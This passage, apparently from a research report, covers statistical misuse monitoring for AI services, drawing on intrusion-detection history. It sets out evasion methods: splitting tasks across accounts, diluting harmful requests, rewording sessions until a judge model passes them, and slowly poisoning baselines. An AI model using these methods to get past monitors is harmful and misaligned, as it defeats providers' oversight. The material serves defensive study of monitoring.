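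Bro had flagged 122 sources that day, while the sequential test found almost 14,000 scanners. The laboratory normally blocked scanners automatically, but its blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day, so someone would still have to decide which scanners were worth blocking.

### The cost in memory

The cumulative sum described earlier stores one number per account. The sequential test has to store more, because it counts only first contacts and so must keep a list of every address that each source has tried. An attacker can exploit this by sending a flood of packets with forged source addresses, since the monitor opens a new record for each new source. If the operator limits the memory, the attacker can fill it and then scan without being recorded. This is less of a problem for AI providers, whose customers need an account before they can send anything.

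The lower threshold saves memory but creates a weakness. In the published tests, the monitor stopped checking a source once it had classified it as honest, which could happen after four successes in a row. An attacker could therefore behave well at first and start scanning later, much like a bust-out fraudster. A cumulative sum doesn't have this weakness, but neither method fully solves a related problem that Jung and colleagues mention. A scanner can mix in connections to servers it already knows about, so that each success offsets a failure.

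Failed connections have also become weaker evidence of scanning on some networks. Alsaleh and van Oorschot (2011), in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, note that machines and services now come and go on many networks. An honest visitor's connection can fail because a computer that was on yesterday is off today, which brings θ₀ closer to θ₁ and makes the test slower.

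### From failed connections to refused requests

On an AI service, the closest equivalent of a failed connection is a refused request. In the biology experiment described earlier, GPT-5 answered 48.3% of the pieces of the divided questions. If it refused 1% of honest users' requests, each refusal would multiply the odds of misuse by about 52 and each answer would roughly halve them. About nine requests, on average, would then raise an account's probability of misuse from one in 10,000 to 99%, however slowly the requests arrived.

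This calculation is optimistic. It treats refusals as independent, but the nurse who asks about overdoses would also get several refusals in a row. It also works only if the campaign is refused often, and most agents in the simulated company seldom refused any piece of a divided task. Matched benign requests would not change the ratio.

### Password guessing from many machines

Jung and colleagues judged each source separately and did not try to detect scans divided among many sources. By 2008, attackers were already dividing password guessing among many machines. *Low, slow, distributed SSH username brute forcing* (Haugsness, 2008) describes a server that received 216 login attempts in 32 hours, 138 of them from unique addresses. (SSH is a standard way of logging in to a remote computer.) Common blocking programs ban an address after several failures, but few of these addresses failed more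 than once or twice. However, the usernames ran in alphabetical order from one machine to the next, a pattern honest users would never produce by accident.

Javed and Paxson (2013), in *Detecting Stealthy, Distributed SSH Brute-Forcing*, looked for such attacks in Lawrence Berkeley laboratory records from 2005 to 2012, which included 12.9 million login attempts on 2,243 servers. They first removed 7,476 sources that a simple rule would catch because they had at least 20 failed logins on one server within an hour and no successful ones. The attackers they then found averaged about two attempts per server per hour, which looks much like a user mistyping a password.

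The method detects that an attack is happening before it tries to identify the attackers. It counts failed logins across the whole site in batches of 100 attempts, regardless of who made them. Batches work better than hourly counts because an hour on a quiet night may contain only four attempts, and 25 failures out of 50 are much stronger evidence of an attack than two out of four. A fast attack also fills batches sooner, so the monitor detects it sooner.

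Honest users failed about 7 in 100 login attempts, with a standard deviation of 4.24. If their failures had been independent, the standard deviation would have been about 2.6. People who have forgotten a password tend to fail several times in a row, so Javed and Paxson used a distribution that allows for the extra variation.

They then ran a cumulative sum on the batches. Each batch adds its number of failures minus 12 (the normal 7 plus a margin of 5), and the monitor raises an alarm when the total passes 20. An attack that adds ten failures to every batch raises the total by 5 each time, so the alarm comes after about five batches, or roughly a day at this site.

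By Javed and Paxson's model, a false alarm should occur once in 3,720 batches. At five batches a day, that is one every two years, or about four over the whole period, although they expected 16. When they ran the monitor on records with the known attacks removed, it raised 12 alarms. Real failures were probably even more bunched together than the model assumed.

### Finding the participants

A site-wide alarm doesn't show who caused it. Javed and Paxson first check whether the alarm persists when they exclude the source with the most failed logins. They set aside the alarms that don't, about three-quarters of the total, because a single machine caused them.

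For the rest, they clear anyone who has logged in before from the same machine under the same username. On a typical day with an attack, this cleared about 100 combinations of machine and user. A past login is strong evidence of innocence because someone who already knows the password doesn't need to guess it. A clean history on an AI account is much weaker evidence, because someone who has used the service honestly may still have a motive to misuse it.

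They then look for what the remaining machines have in common, which they call coordination glue. They draw a graph connecting each machine to the servers or usernames it tried, and look for groups that share many of the same targets. They do this step by hand, which is practical because so few alarms remain.

The method flagged 99 periods as attacks, and nine were false alarms. In 62 of the 90 real attacks, the machines had tried the same set of servers, and in 25 they had all tried the username "root", the standard name for an administrator. The other three had no recognisable pattern. Javed and Paxson identified 9,306 attacking machines and wrongly flagged 37 benign ones. They had no definitive list to check against, so they counted a machine as an attacker if it never logged in successfully, then or later.

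They grouped the 90 periods into 35 campaigns, two of which had broken in. The laboratory apparently never noticed one of the two, in which 431 machines took part in bursts between July and November 2007. Sixteen campaigns also appeared in records from at least one of four other sites, but one seems to have targeted the laboratory specifically, because its 88 machines tried only six usernames, all of them real.

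Many of the attacking machines made few attempts on any one server but tried dozens or hundreds of servers, so counting each machine's failures across the whole site would have caught a large share of the campaigns. Javed and Paxson name three that this count would still have missed. Much of the improvement therefore came from counting failures across the site instead of on each server, and only a few campaigns required the more complicated statistics.

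### How the method scales

The site-wide count is the same whether ten machines or a thousand make the guesses. Javed and Paxson estimated that an attacker could still make about 45 guesses a day across all machines without being detected, which is a tight limit for a site with around 500 logins a day.

On a service with a thousand times as many logins and the same settings, 45,000 guesses a day could go unnoticed. Larger batches would lower that number, because random variation partly averages out. Even if it averaged out perfectly, though, the number would still grow with the square root of the traffic, to about 1,400 a day. An AI provider with millions of users could reduce this problem by monitoring narrow subjects separately, since a small campaign is a larger share of the requests about one unusual laboratory technique than of all requests.

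Attackers' habits can also link machines that share no obvious target. Ghiëtte, Griffioen and Doerr, in *Fingerprinting Tooling used for SSH Compromisation Attempts*, reason that someone who spreads password guessing over many machines will probably run the same software on all of them, because that is simpler and cheaper. A defender who can recognise the software can use it as a link, like the repeated request in Anthropic's Bangladeshi case.

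More recent data also suggest that attackers' habits are a better basis for detection than their rates. *Where The Wild Things Are* (Singh, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) analysed four years of login records from more than 500 servers at CloudLab, a research computing facility. Blocking by rate stopped 66.1% of password-guessing attacks, while a defence based on the usernames that attackers tried stopped 99.5%, with 83% fewer false positives. Attackers can easily slow down, but they still have to guess usernames, and their guesses differ from what real users type.

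### Why anomaly detection disappointed in practice

The successful methods each detect a particular kind of attack. Researchers also spent many years on general anomaly detection, which flags departures from a baseline of normal activity and can in theory catch new kinds of attack. In *Outside the Closed World*, Sommer and Paxson (2010) asked why network operators hardly used such systems despite the many papers about them.

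One reason they give is that machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its examples than at finding things unlike them. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ordinary mail, whereas an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and must treat everything else as suspicious. But normal traffic varies so much that harmless oddities appear constantly.

Mistakes also do more harm in intrusion detection. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses almost nothing, while each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Even a correct alarm may be of little use if it reports only that some traffic was unusual, because the analyst needs to know what happened and whether it matters. Sommer and Paxson call the gap between reporting unusual traffic and explaining what it means the "semantic gap".

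Finally, they found that researchers had little realistic data to test on. The standard public datasets were already about ten years old and partly artificial, so good results on them were weak evidence of performance on a live network.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow target and to understand why a detector works. Javed and Paxson did this three years later by focusing on one kind of attack and modelling how honest users fail. Language models have since narrowed the semantic gap, because they can read a flagged account's history and describe what the person was trying to do. OpenAI's deeper automated reviews presumably benefit from this. The testing problem has lasted longer. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2022) checked 30 papers from leading conferences for ten common methodological errors and found at least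 three in every paper.

A detector also needs a record of normal behaviour that contains no attacks, which is hard to get. Javed and Paxson removed every machine that had never logged in successfully, then examined 13 others that had failed almost every time. One was used by an attacker who had broken in, six were running badly configured programs, and they couldn't classify the other six. They also found automated jobs that the laboratory's administrators didn't know about or had forgotten. If experts can't fully separate attacks from normal use in records they have studied closely, a system that updates its baseline automatically will probably include some attacks in it.

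## How can a baseline drift until misuse looks normal?

A monitor that keeps updating its baseline can come to accept misuse as normal if the misuse grows slowly enough. With simple settings, an account could be sending six times its usual number of requests after a month without setting off an alarm. A second alarm tied to a fixed reference would catch the increase in about a week, but would also flag honest customers whose use had grown. Researchers have shown that attackers can gradually retrain network monitors in this way, but there appear to be no published tests of the method against monitors of language-model use.

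### Why monitors relearn

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987), an early paper on automatic intrusion detection, proposed comparing each computer user's activity with a statistical profile of that user's past behaviour. It warned that someone might escape detection by changing their behaviour gradually.

A profile that never changed would avoid this problem but would soon be out of date. Many detectors need periodic retraining because ordinary data shift over time, as Huang, Joseph and colleagues explain in *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2011). A customer of an AI service may launch a product and triple its traffic overnight, and the monitor should then learn the new level. But a growing misuse campaign can produce the same daily counts as a growing business. An attacker can also hide a deliberate change inside a genuine one, as *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under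 Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020) points out. The weeks after a popular new model comes out would be a good time to do this.

Human reviewers' standards can drift even when the traffic stays the same. After closing a hundred similar flags as harmless, a reviewer may read the next one less carefully or ask for a higher threshold. If the provider trains its classifier on reviewers' decisions, the classifier learns the same leniency. Reviewers also see mostly what the monitor flags, so once a baseline has risen, they have few chances to correct it. Huang and colleagues describe a similar gap in spam filtering, where users notice spam that reaches their inbox but are less likely to notice real mail that the filter has hidden.

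### A moving average held at its limit

Suppose an account normally sends 100 requests a day. The monitor keeps a moving average that gives each new day a weight of 0.1:

new baseline = 0.9 × old baseline + 0.1 × today's requests

Consider a monitor that raises an alarm when an account's daily requests exceed 1.5 times its baseline, which starts at 100. If the account sends 150 requests on the first day, there is no alarm, and the baseline rises to 105. The next day's limit is therefore 157. If the account keeps sending as many requests as the limit allows, the baseline rises by 5% a day. After 30 days the baseline is 432, and the account has sent nearly 7,000 more requests than it would have at 100 a day.

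A second alarm, fixed at twice the original level, or 200 requests, would fire on day 7. This would limit the creep but not prevent it, because someone who knew about the alarm could rise to 200 and stay there, making about 2,800 extra requests in the month. A cumulative sum measured against a fixed normal rate would also respond to the steady excess.

Leaving flagged days out of the average doesn't stop a careful campaign from raising the baseline, because none of its days are flagged. It also hurts honest customers whose use grows. If an account jumps from 100 to 300 requests a day, the monitor flags each day and leaves it out of the average, so the baseline stays near 100 and the flags continue.

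A slower average is safer but takes longer to adapt. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, activity at the limit raises the baseline by only 16% in a month. But an honest customer whose use triples would trigger alarms for 69 days instead of seven, assuming the average includes flagged days.

### Poisoning a network monitor

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) tests a more elaborate detector on traffic data from Abilene, a US research network with 12 hubs. The detector uses measurements taken every five minutes on 54 links. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, so a method called principal component analysis (PCA) can summarise most of it in a few patterns, four in this case. The detector raises an alarm when too much of the traffic doesn't fit these patterns.

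The imagined attacker controls one hub and plans to flood a target with traffic. During the week when the detector is learning, the attacker sends irregular junk traffic along the same route. PCA finds the patterns that account for the most variation, so the route's large swings become part of what the detector treats as normal. The later flood then fits those patterns better.

On clean data, the detector missed about 4% of floods. Junk traffic that raised average traffic on the affected links by 4% doubled the miss rate, and a 10% increase raised it to 24%. Huang and colleagues, who include most of the same researchers, later reported a miss rate of 28% for a 10% increase.

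Those attacks took a single week. The researchers also tried a gradual version, which they called Boiling Frog poisoning, in which the attacker added more junk each week and the detector retrained on the previous week's traffic. With traffic growing by 5% a week, the attacker had a 50% chance of evading detection after three weeks. In the experiments Huang and colleagues describe, the detector discarded everything it had flagged before retraining. As with the moving average, discarding flagged traffic didn't stop the baseline from drifting, because each week's detector let through some junk, which then helped train the next one.

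In 2009 the group published a defence called ANTIDOTE. Ordinary PCA measures variation by squaring each deviation, so a measurement ten times as far from the average counts a hundred times as much. ANTIDOTE looks for patterns with a large median deviation, which a few extreme measurements barely affect, and it sets its alarm threshold in a similarly robust way. Huang and colleagues say this substantially reduces the influence of outliers and lets the detector reject poisoned data. Giving PCA more patterns had not helped.

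A median is reliable only while most of the data come from legitimate use. That is a fair assumption for a network that carries many people's traffic, but a bad one for a single account's history, because the person misusing the account may have produced all of it.

### How far an attacker can move a baseline

*Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) works out how much this difference matters. Its detector represents each request as a point, keeps the average of past points as its centre, and flags anything more than a fixed radius away. The attacker adds points just inside the radius, all in the same direction, to drag the centre towards a request the detector would otherwise flag. Kloft and Laskov assume that the attacker knows the algorithm and all the training data, so their results describe the worst case.

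Let n be the number of points the detector starts with, i the number the attacker has added, and D the distance the centre has moved, measured in radii. If the detector never forgets anything,

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so moving the centre by five radii takes at least 147 times as many points as the detector started with. But such a detector adapts more and more slowly to honest changes. If it keeps a fixed memory of n points and averages out the old ones, then

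D = i/n

and five radii take only five times n. Kloft and Laskov conclude that this cannot be considered secure. The moving average in the earlier example follows the same rule with n = 10. Its baseline grows even faster because the permitted margin is half the baseline, so it widens as the baseline rises.

Both results assume that the attacker supplies all the new data. If the attacker supplies only a share ν and the rest is honest and steady, the average movement has a ceiling:

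D ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

However long the attack lasts, an attacker who controls 5% of the data can move the centre by at most about 0.05 radii on average, and one who controls half the data can move it by at most one radius.

Kloft and Laskov checked this on 2,950 ordinary requests to a real web server and 20 kinds of attack. The attacks lay only 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so an attacker would need to supply 5% to 15% of the traffic to make them look normal. For one attack, the formula gave a critical share of 15.2%, and in simulation the attack succeeded at 16% and failed at 14%.

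For an AI provider, whose history the baseline learns from therefore matters more than which averaging formula it uses. Someone who controls an account can shift a baseline learned from that account alone without limit, but the shift is limited if the baseline is learned from many accounts and most of them are honest. The 5% to 15% range applies to those web requests, though, and nobody knows the equivalent for language-model traffic.

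### What each defence costs

The table compares five defences using the earlier account, which starts at 100 requests a day and triggers an alarm above 1.5 times its baseline. The middle column shows how many requests a patient campaign could send on day 60 without triggering an alarm. The last column shows how long an honest customer would keep triggering alarms after a sudden, permanent rise to 300 requests a day.

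| Rule | Requests possible on day 60 | Alarms after an honest rise to 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Moving average alone | 2,670 | 7 days |
| Moving average with a second, fixed alarm above 200 | 200 | until someone resets the reference |
| Moving average that can rise at most 10% a month | 181 | about 7 months |
| Median of the account's last 30 days | 506 | 15 days |
| Average of 20 similar accounts on the same day | 154 | as long as the account differs from the others |
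| Moving average that learns from each day 30 days later | 221 | 37 days |

These are invented settings, and different ones would change the order. But every defence in the table makes an honest customer wait longer.

A fixed reference at least alerts a person to the growth. That person then has to decide whether to reset it, and if they approve every plausible request for a higher limit, the baseline still creeps up, only in larger steps. Capping each update slows the creep but doesn't stop it, because a baseline that rises 10% a month more than triples in a year. Caps also cause problems for growing businesses, many of which would need exemptions.

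The median works poorly here because all of the account's data comes from the campaign. It stays at 100 for two weeks, then jumps to 150 once the busier days outnumber the others.

Comparing an account with similar ones limits the campaign most. It also copes well with changes that affect everybody, such as a new model that doubles everyone's use, because the whole group moves together. But it can make honest people with unusual jobs look suspicious, such as the network engineer whose normal work triggers flags every day. It also depends on most of the group being honest. If ten of the twenty accounts belonged to the campaign, each could reach 300 requests a day, and if two-thirds did, there would be no ceiling. A proxy network with thousands of similar accounts might make up much of a group even if its operators didn't intend it.

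Delayed learning is most useful if the provider discovers the misuse during the delay and removes it from the data. Otherwise, the delay mainly postpones the drift. If the delay were longer than Anthropic's 30-day retention period, reviewers would often have nothing left to reread when deciding what the monitor should learn.

All of these rules still allow the 50 extra requests a day that fit within the original margin, so someone misusing the service who needs only a few requests has no reason to move the baseline.

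Retrained classifiers need a different kind of fixed reference. Huang and colleagues describe a spam filter defence that trains the filter with and without each new message, then tests both versions on messages whose correct labels are known. If the new message causes substantially more errors, the defence discards it. The defence rejected every message in one family of poisoning attacks. Applying it to ordinary training mail lowered the filter's accuracy on legitimate messages from 98% to 95% and raised its accuracy on spam from 80% to 87%. The attack messages were easy to reject because each did a lot of damage by itself, but each example from a slow campaign might do very little, so this defence could miss it.

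### Evidence from language models

Safety classifiers for language models become outdated. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on one month of jailbreaks and harmless requests from 2023, then tested it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. The harmless requests came from real users, but most of the jailbreaks were simulated by drawing daily samples from 76 published templates according to their popularity on a website.

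Piet and colleagues then retrained the detector every week on its own verdicts instead of new human labels. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, this cut the share of jailbreaks it missed over the whole period from about 4% to 0.3%, and worked as well as having people label everything. This worked because jailbreaks changed slowly enough for each week's detector to recognise most of those that appeared the next week.

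This is good evidence for frequent retraining when attackers aren't trying to influence it. Piet and colleagues assume that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. An attacker who did adapt might exploit the retraining, because a harmful request that the detector passes becomes an example of harmless use in the next round. The experiment doesn't show how well that would work, and it covers single messages rather than an account's behaviour over time.

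They also built a second detector that doesn't learn from traffic. It tests whether a suspicious prompt gets a model to answer other questions known to be harmful. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks, while the retrained detector missed 0.2%. But it caught some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector missed. Slow changes in traffic can't alter a test like this, so it could serve as a fixed reference.

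*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) more directly tests a fixed reference, using a monitor that compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a frozen sample of earlier ones and raises an alarm if the two distributions differ too much. The monitor detected 86.8% of the changes in the test, and detection took about 40 prompts on average with the 100-score window. However, most of these changes replaced harmless prompts with harmful ones, which is far more obvious than a campaign that grows by a few per cent a day.

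Leong's monitor also raised 5.4 times as many false alarms on varied traffic like that of a real service, unless it was first recalibrated on representative traffic. If that traffic already includes a misuse campaign, recalibration will make the campaign part of the new baseline.

Model updates cause a similar problem. Some safety classifiers work on embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents text, and an update changes those numbers. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) found that such classifiers can fail badly after embeddings drift by only 1% to 2%, and recommends retraining them with every model update. A provider that follows this advice can't keep the same classifier for years, but it could test each new version on the same set of labelled conversations, adding to the set as new kinds of misuse appear.

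*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) proposes a way to notice drift without waiting for new labels. The method estimates how likely each of a classifier's verdicts is to agree with the provider's policy, and monitors those estimates over time. This could reveal that the classifier has become less reliable, but it wouldn't by itself show whether someone had caused the change on purpose.

*Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems* (2026) reports that, even in that older field, deliberate corruption of training data has received much less direct study than evasion of a finished detector. For language models, a direct test would add a slowly growing campaign to realistic account histories, let the monitor retrain as usual, and measure the delay before an alarm and the number of honest accounts flagged. Providers are in the best position to run this test because,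 as Piet and colleagues note, privacy restrictions keep outside researchers from using the providers' real traffic.

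## What do monitors that remember earlier requests achieve?

Monitors that remember earlier requests catch more misuse spread across requests than monitors that judge each request alone, but they still miss much of it and interrupt many honest users. In a 2026 test with simulated traffic, a monitor that compared activity across accounts caught 65.8% of hacking campaigns. An ordinary monitor caught 55% when both were set to wrongly refuse about one in seventy harmless conversations.

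A monitor that reads a complete history of requests can do worse than one that reads a short selection from it, because harmful requests are harder to spot among many harmless ones.

### An early version for image classifiers

An image classifier can mislabel a picture after a change too slight for a person to notice. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier finds such a change by trial and error, sending thousands of nearly identical pictures and checking the labels. Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed keeping each account's recent pictures and measuring the average distance from a new picture to the 50 nearest of them. If that distance was too small, the provider would cancel the account. They set the limit so that it would flag 0.1% of ordinary pictures.

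One standard attack needed about 14,700 pictures and set off the monitor 288 times, so the attacker would have lost 288 accounts. Another needed 325,000 pictures and set it off 6,377 times. In both cases the monitor detected the attack once every 51 pictures, which is about as fast as it can if it needs 50 earlier pictures for comparison. Both attacks still succeeded every time. The defence only made them more expensive, by an amount that depended on the price of an account.

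Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, consider that price low enough to make the defence trivial to break. Later designs such as Blacklight therefore compared each picture with recent pictures from all accounts, and rejected close matches instead of banning accounts. Blacklight cleared its memory once a day, but its designers estimated that an attacker who waited for each reset would need about three years to complete an attack.

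No existing attack succeeded against Blacklight, a stateful defence. Feng and colleagues then tested it and three other stateful defences against attacks that adapted to them, and the attacks' success rates rose from nearly 0% to nearly 100%. The defences were vulnerable because every rejection gave the attacker information about what they treated as similar. More recent work, such as *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), looks for patterns over time in the classifier's answers as well as similarity.

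Providers of language models have a harder problem because the pieces of a divided task can be about quite different things, whereas an attack on an image classifier has to search by sending similar pictures.

### Rereading one conversation as it grows

The shortest useful memory for a monitor is a single conversation. In 2025, Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues proposed a sequential monitor that rereads the conversation after each new message and estimates whether the requests so far together serve a harmful goal. They found that mixing in unrelated harmless requests made the goal harder to recognise.

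Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, retested this monitor and several others on the same set of divided tasks, 582 of them harmful and 583 harmless. To turn each list of requests into a full transcript, a language model simulated both the agent and its tools. The researchers also made a second version of the harmful transcripts with harmless requests mixed in.

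The table shows three scores for each monitor. AUC is the chance that the monitor rates a random harmful transcript as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Recall is the share of harmful transcripts the monitor flags when it is allowed to wrongly flag up to 10% of harmless ones. The last column is the share of transcripts in which the first flag came after the agent had committed to something harmful but before it had achieved the final goal.

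| What the monitor reads and judges | AUC | Recall | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current message only | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| Whole conversation, judging the tasks together | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% |
| Whole conversation, judging the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% |
| Quotations picked from the conversation by another model | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% |
| Yueh-Han Chen and colleagues' simplest prompt | 0.945 | 94.4% | 13.6% |

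Memory helps a monitor decide whether a conversation is harmful. Rereading the conversation raised recall from 78% to about 95%. Monitors were much worse at timing their flags, and nearly all the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

Pramod and colleagues count an early flag as a failure because it interrupts work that may still be harmless. But an early flag can still prevent the damage, so it would be odd to treat it as equal to a late one. Of the 21 early flags they examined, only one came before the conversation contained anything harmful. Allowing a margin of four messages raised the timing scores of five monitors by 14 to 27 points. On the other hand, they chose the thresholds using the same transcripts they scored. Choosing them on separate transcripts lowered the timing scores by about 12 points on average.

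The 10% allowance is also very generous, since it would mean up to 100,000 flags for every million harmless conversations.

The monitors also had trouble with refusals. In one set of transcripts, the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have started doing harm. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts. Such a flag is a false alarm if the monitor is deciding whether to stop an agent, but it may be useful if the monitor is gathering evidence about a user, because a refused request is still informative.

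### Remembering one user's requests

A user can start a new conversation for each piece of a task, so the next step is a monitor that remembers requests across conversations. The simplest way is a rolling window, in which a classifier reads the user's most recent requests. Brown and colleagues tested windows of fewer than 100 requests because their classifiers couldn't read more at once. These worked well when about half the requests were harmful, but failed when the user mixed in many harmless ones, a tactic called dilution.

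Suppose a user has sent 400 requests, and 20 harmful ones are spread evenly among them. A window of the last 30 requests would contain only one or two of the harmful ones, which are easy to overlook.

Brown and colleagues therefore tried a buffer that keeps the 30 most suspicious requests, however old they are. A classifier scores each request as it arrives. A second model then reads the whole buffer from most to least suspicious and decides whether the user is harmful. If so, the provider refuses the user's later requests.

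If the first classifier were perfect, all 20 harmful requests would be in the buffer. In the experiment, its AUC was only 0.76, even after the researchers had trained it on examples of the attack. At that AUC, if the scores of harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width, about six of the 20 would reach the buffer, which is still four times as many as in the window.

How much the buffer helped depended on the model reading it. It raised the AUC of Llama 3 70B from 0.71 to 0.86, but that of the much smaller Llama Guard 3 8B only from 0.76 to 0.79. Judging 30 requests at once requires some reasoning about how they might fit together, which larger models do better.

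Even an AUC of 0.86 is far below what a provider needs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, a monitor with that AUC would catch about 21% of harmful users if it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless ones, and about 6% if it wrongly flagged 0.1%. The test was harder than real use in one respect, because its harmless requests came from dividing WMDP questions, which are about dangerous subjects that most real users never ask about.

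Dilution also works against the buffer, but it takes more harmless requests. Brown and colleagues found that dilution could still significantly raise the false-positive rate of every classifier they considered. If the user in the example sent 4,000 requests instead of 400, still with 20 harmful ones, more harmless requests would get high scores by chance, so only one or two of the harmful ones would reach the buffer. The buffer would then do no better than the window did with 400 requests. But the extra requests cost money, and a volume check might flag them.

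A buffer with no time limit also becomes less fair to honest users as they send more requests, because the 30 most suspicious of someone's 10,000 requests will look worse than the 30 most suspicious of their first 100. Deleting old entries would reduce this problem, and a 30-day retention limit like Anthropic's would usually require it, but deletion would also remove a slow campaign's early requests.

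### When a monitor reads everything

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a model that can read very long texts makes selection unnecessary. It used CSTM-Bench, a benchmark with 26 attacks that are each spread over about 24 sessions with a company's AI agent. Some attacks try to extract confidential data piece by piece, and others gradually corrupt the agent's instructions. The benchmark also has 14 ordinary harmless histories and 14 that look like attacks but aren't.

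Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge in three setups. In the first, it read each session separately, and the monitor raised an alarm if any session looked harmful. In the second, it read the full log of all sessions. In the third, it read a buffer of up to 50 entries, chosen mainly for how unusual they were.

Azarafrooz then made the attacks harder to detect. Another model reworded each session that the first arrangement had flagged, until the judge accepted it or the model ran out of attempts. The rewording succeeded for 90 of 113 sessions. The false alarms stayed the same because the harmless histories had not changed.

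| What the judge reads | Original attacks caught | Reworded attacks caught | False alarms, ordinary histories | False alarms, confusing histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Buffer of up to 50 entries | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

Dilution can defeat a monitor even when it can see all the evidence. In six reworded attacks, the judge flagged at least one session when it read that session alone, but found nothing wrong when it read the full log. The log never filled more than 15% of the text the judge could read at once, so nothing had dropped out of view as it does with a rolling window. After the rewording, most sessions looked like authorised work, and the judge apparently treated the few odd ones as noise.

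The buffer reduced this problem, but the samples are small. A monitor that caught 19 of 26 attacks could have a true detection rate from about 54% to 86%, and one that caught 13 could have a rate from 32% to 68%. A monitor that raised no false alarms in 14 ordinary histories could still have a true false-alarm rate of nearly 20%. Azarafrooz says that most of the differences are too small for the sample to confirm, and that the benchmark is meant to compare general designs.

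The rewording targeted the judge that read single sessions, so an attacker who adapted to the buffer might do better against it. Because the buffer selects unusual entries, it would be unlikely to keep matched benign requests.

### Comparing activity across accounts

A buffer for each user is not much use if every piece of a task comes from a different account. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues found that hacking agents whose work was divided among accounts could take more than twice as many actions as earlier kinds of attack before an ordinary monitor detected them. They built a monitor that looks for related activity across the whole service while requests are still arriving. It works in five steps:

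1. An ordinary monitor, in this case the small OpenAI model GPT-4.1 mini, reads the current conversation and gives it a suspicion score from 0 to 1.
2. The system turns the conversation into an embedding, which places conversations about similar activity close together.
3. It compares the embedding with the centre of each existing cluster of conversations. The new conversation joins the nearest cluster and moves its centre slightly, or starts a new cluster if none is close enough.
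4. Each cluster keeps its most suspicious conversations, without duplicates, and the system adds up the highest scores.
5. A second model reviews the request if the total passes a threshold, or if the request itself is suspicious but not quite suspicious enough to refuse. It reads the request together with the cluster's most suspicious entries, then allows or refuses it.

A high total doesn't trigger a review unless several conversations in the cluster also score above a minimum, so a single alarming one isn't enough. The second model is instructed to treat similar steps in different sessions as much stronger evidence than repetition within one session.

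This design adds up evidence across clusters of similar activity instead of within each account, so the provider doesn't need to link the accounts. But similar content doesn't prove that people are working together, and a cluster can just as easily contain strangers with the same interests. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) examines this problem.

For the test, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues hid 50 simulated hacking campaigns among recorded conversations with coding agents and web assistants, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The table compares the new monitor with an ordinary one that used the same model. Each row for the new monitor shows a different setting, so its best recall and its lowest false-positive rate don't occur together.

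| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations with a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 | Across accounts, stricter setting | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts, looser setting | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |

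At a false-positive rate of 1.47%, the monitor would wrongly interrupt 14,700 conversations per million. If ten campaigns were hidden among those million, it would catch six or seven, with about 2,200 wrongful interruptions for each campaign caught. At the looser setting, it would catch eight or nine and interrupt 43,000 harmless conversations, or about 5,000 for each campaign caught.

Those estimates hold only if the monitor would work as well when campaigns are much rarer than in the test. It probably wouldn't, because its advantage over the ordinary monitor shrank as the harmless traffic grew. A larger service has more harmless conversations that resemble any given campaign, and they end up in the same clusters as the campaign. Javed and Paxson's count of failed logins had a similar weakness on busy sites.

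The effect on security professionals is also unclear. The harmless traffic was mostly software work and web browsing, and the test's rules prohibited hacking exercises. According to the instructions given to the second model, these rules can block legitimate defensive work.

"Caught" has a weak meaning here too, because a campaign counted as caught once the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. One refusal might delay an attacker without stopping the campaign. This definition also helps explain why the ordinary monitor did fairly well, since a long campaign gives even a monitor without memory many chances to refuse a harmful request.

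The new monitor acted sooner. At the looser setting, the 99th percentile for harmful steps before a refusal was about 25, compared with 37 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68.3% of campaigns. This measure counts missed campaigns at their full length, so it partly reflects how many each monitor missed.

The extra checks barely slowed about 99% of requests, because comparing a request with the cluster centres is quick and only a few requests have to wait for the second model. Regrouping all earlier conversations each time would have been far too slow.

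### Two months of deliberate attacks

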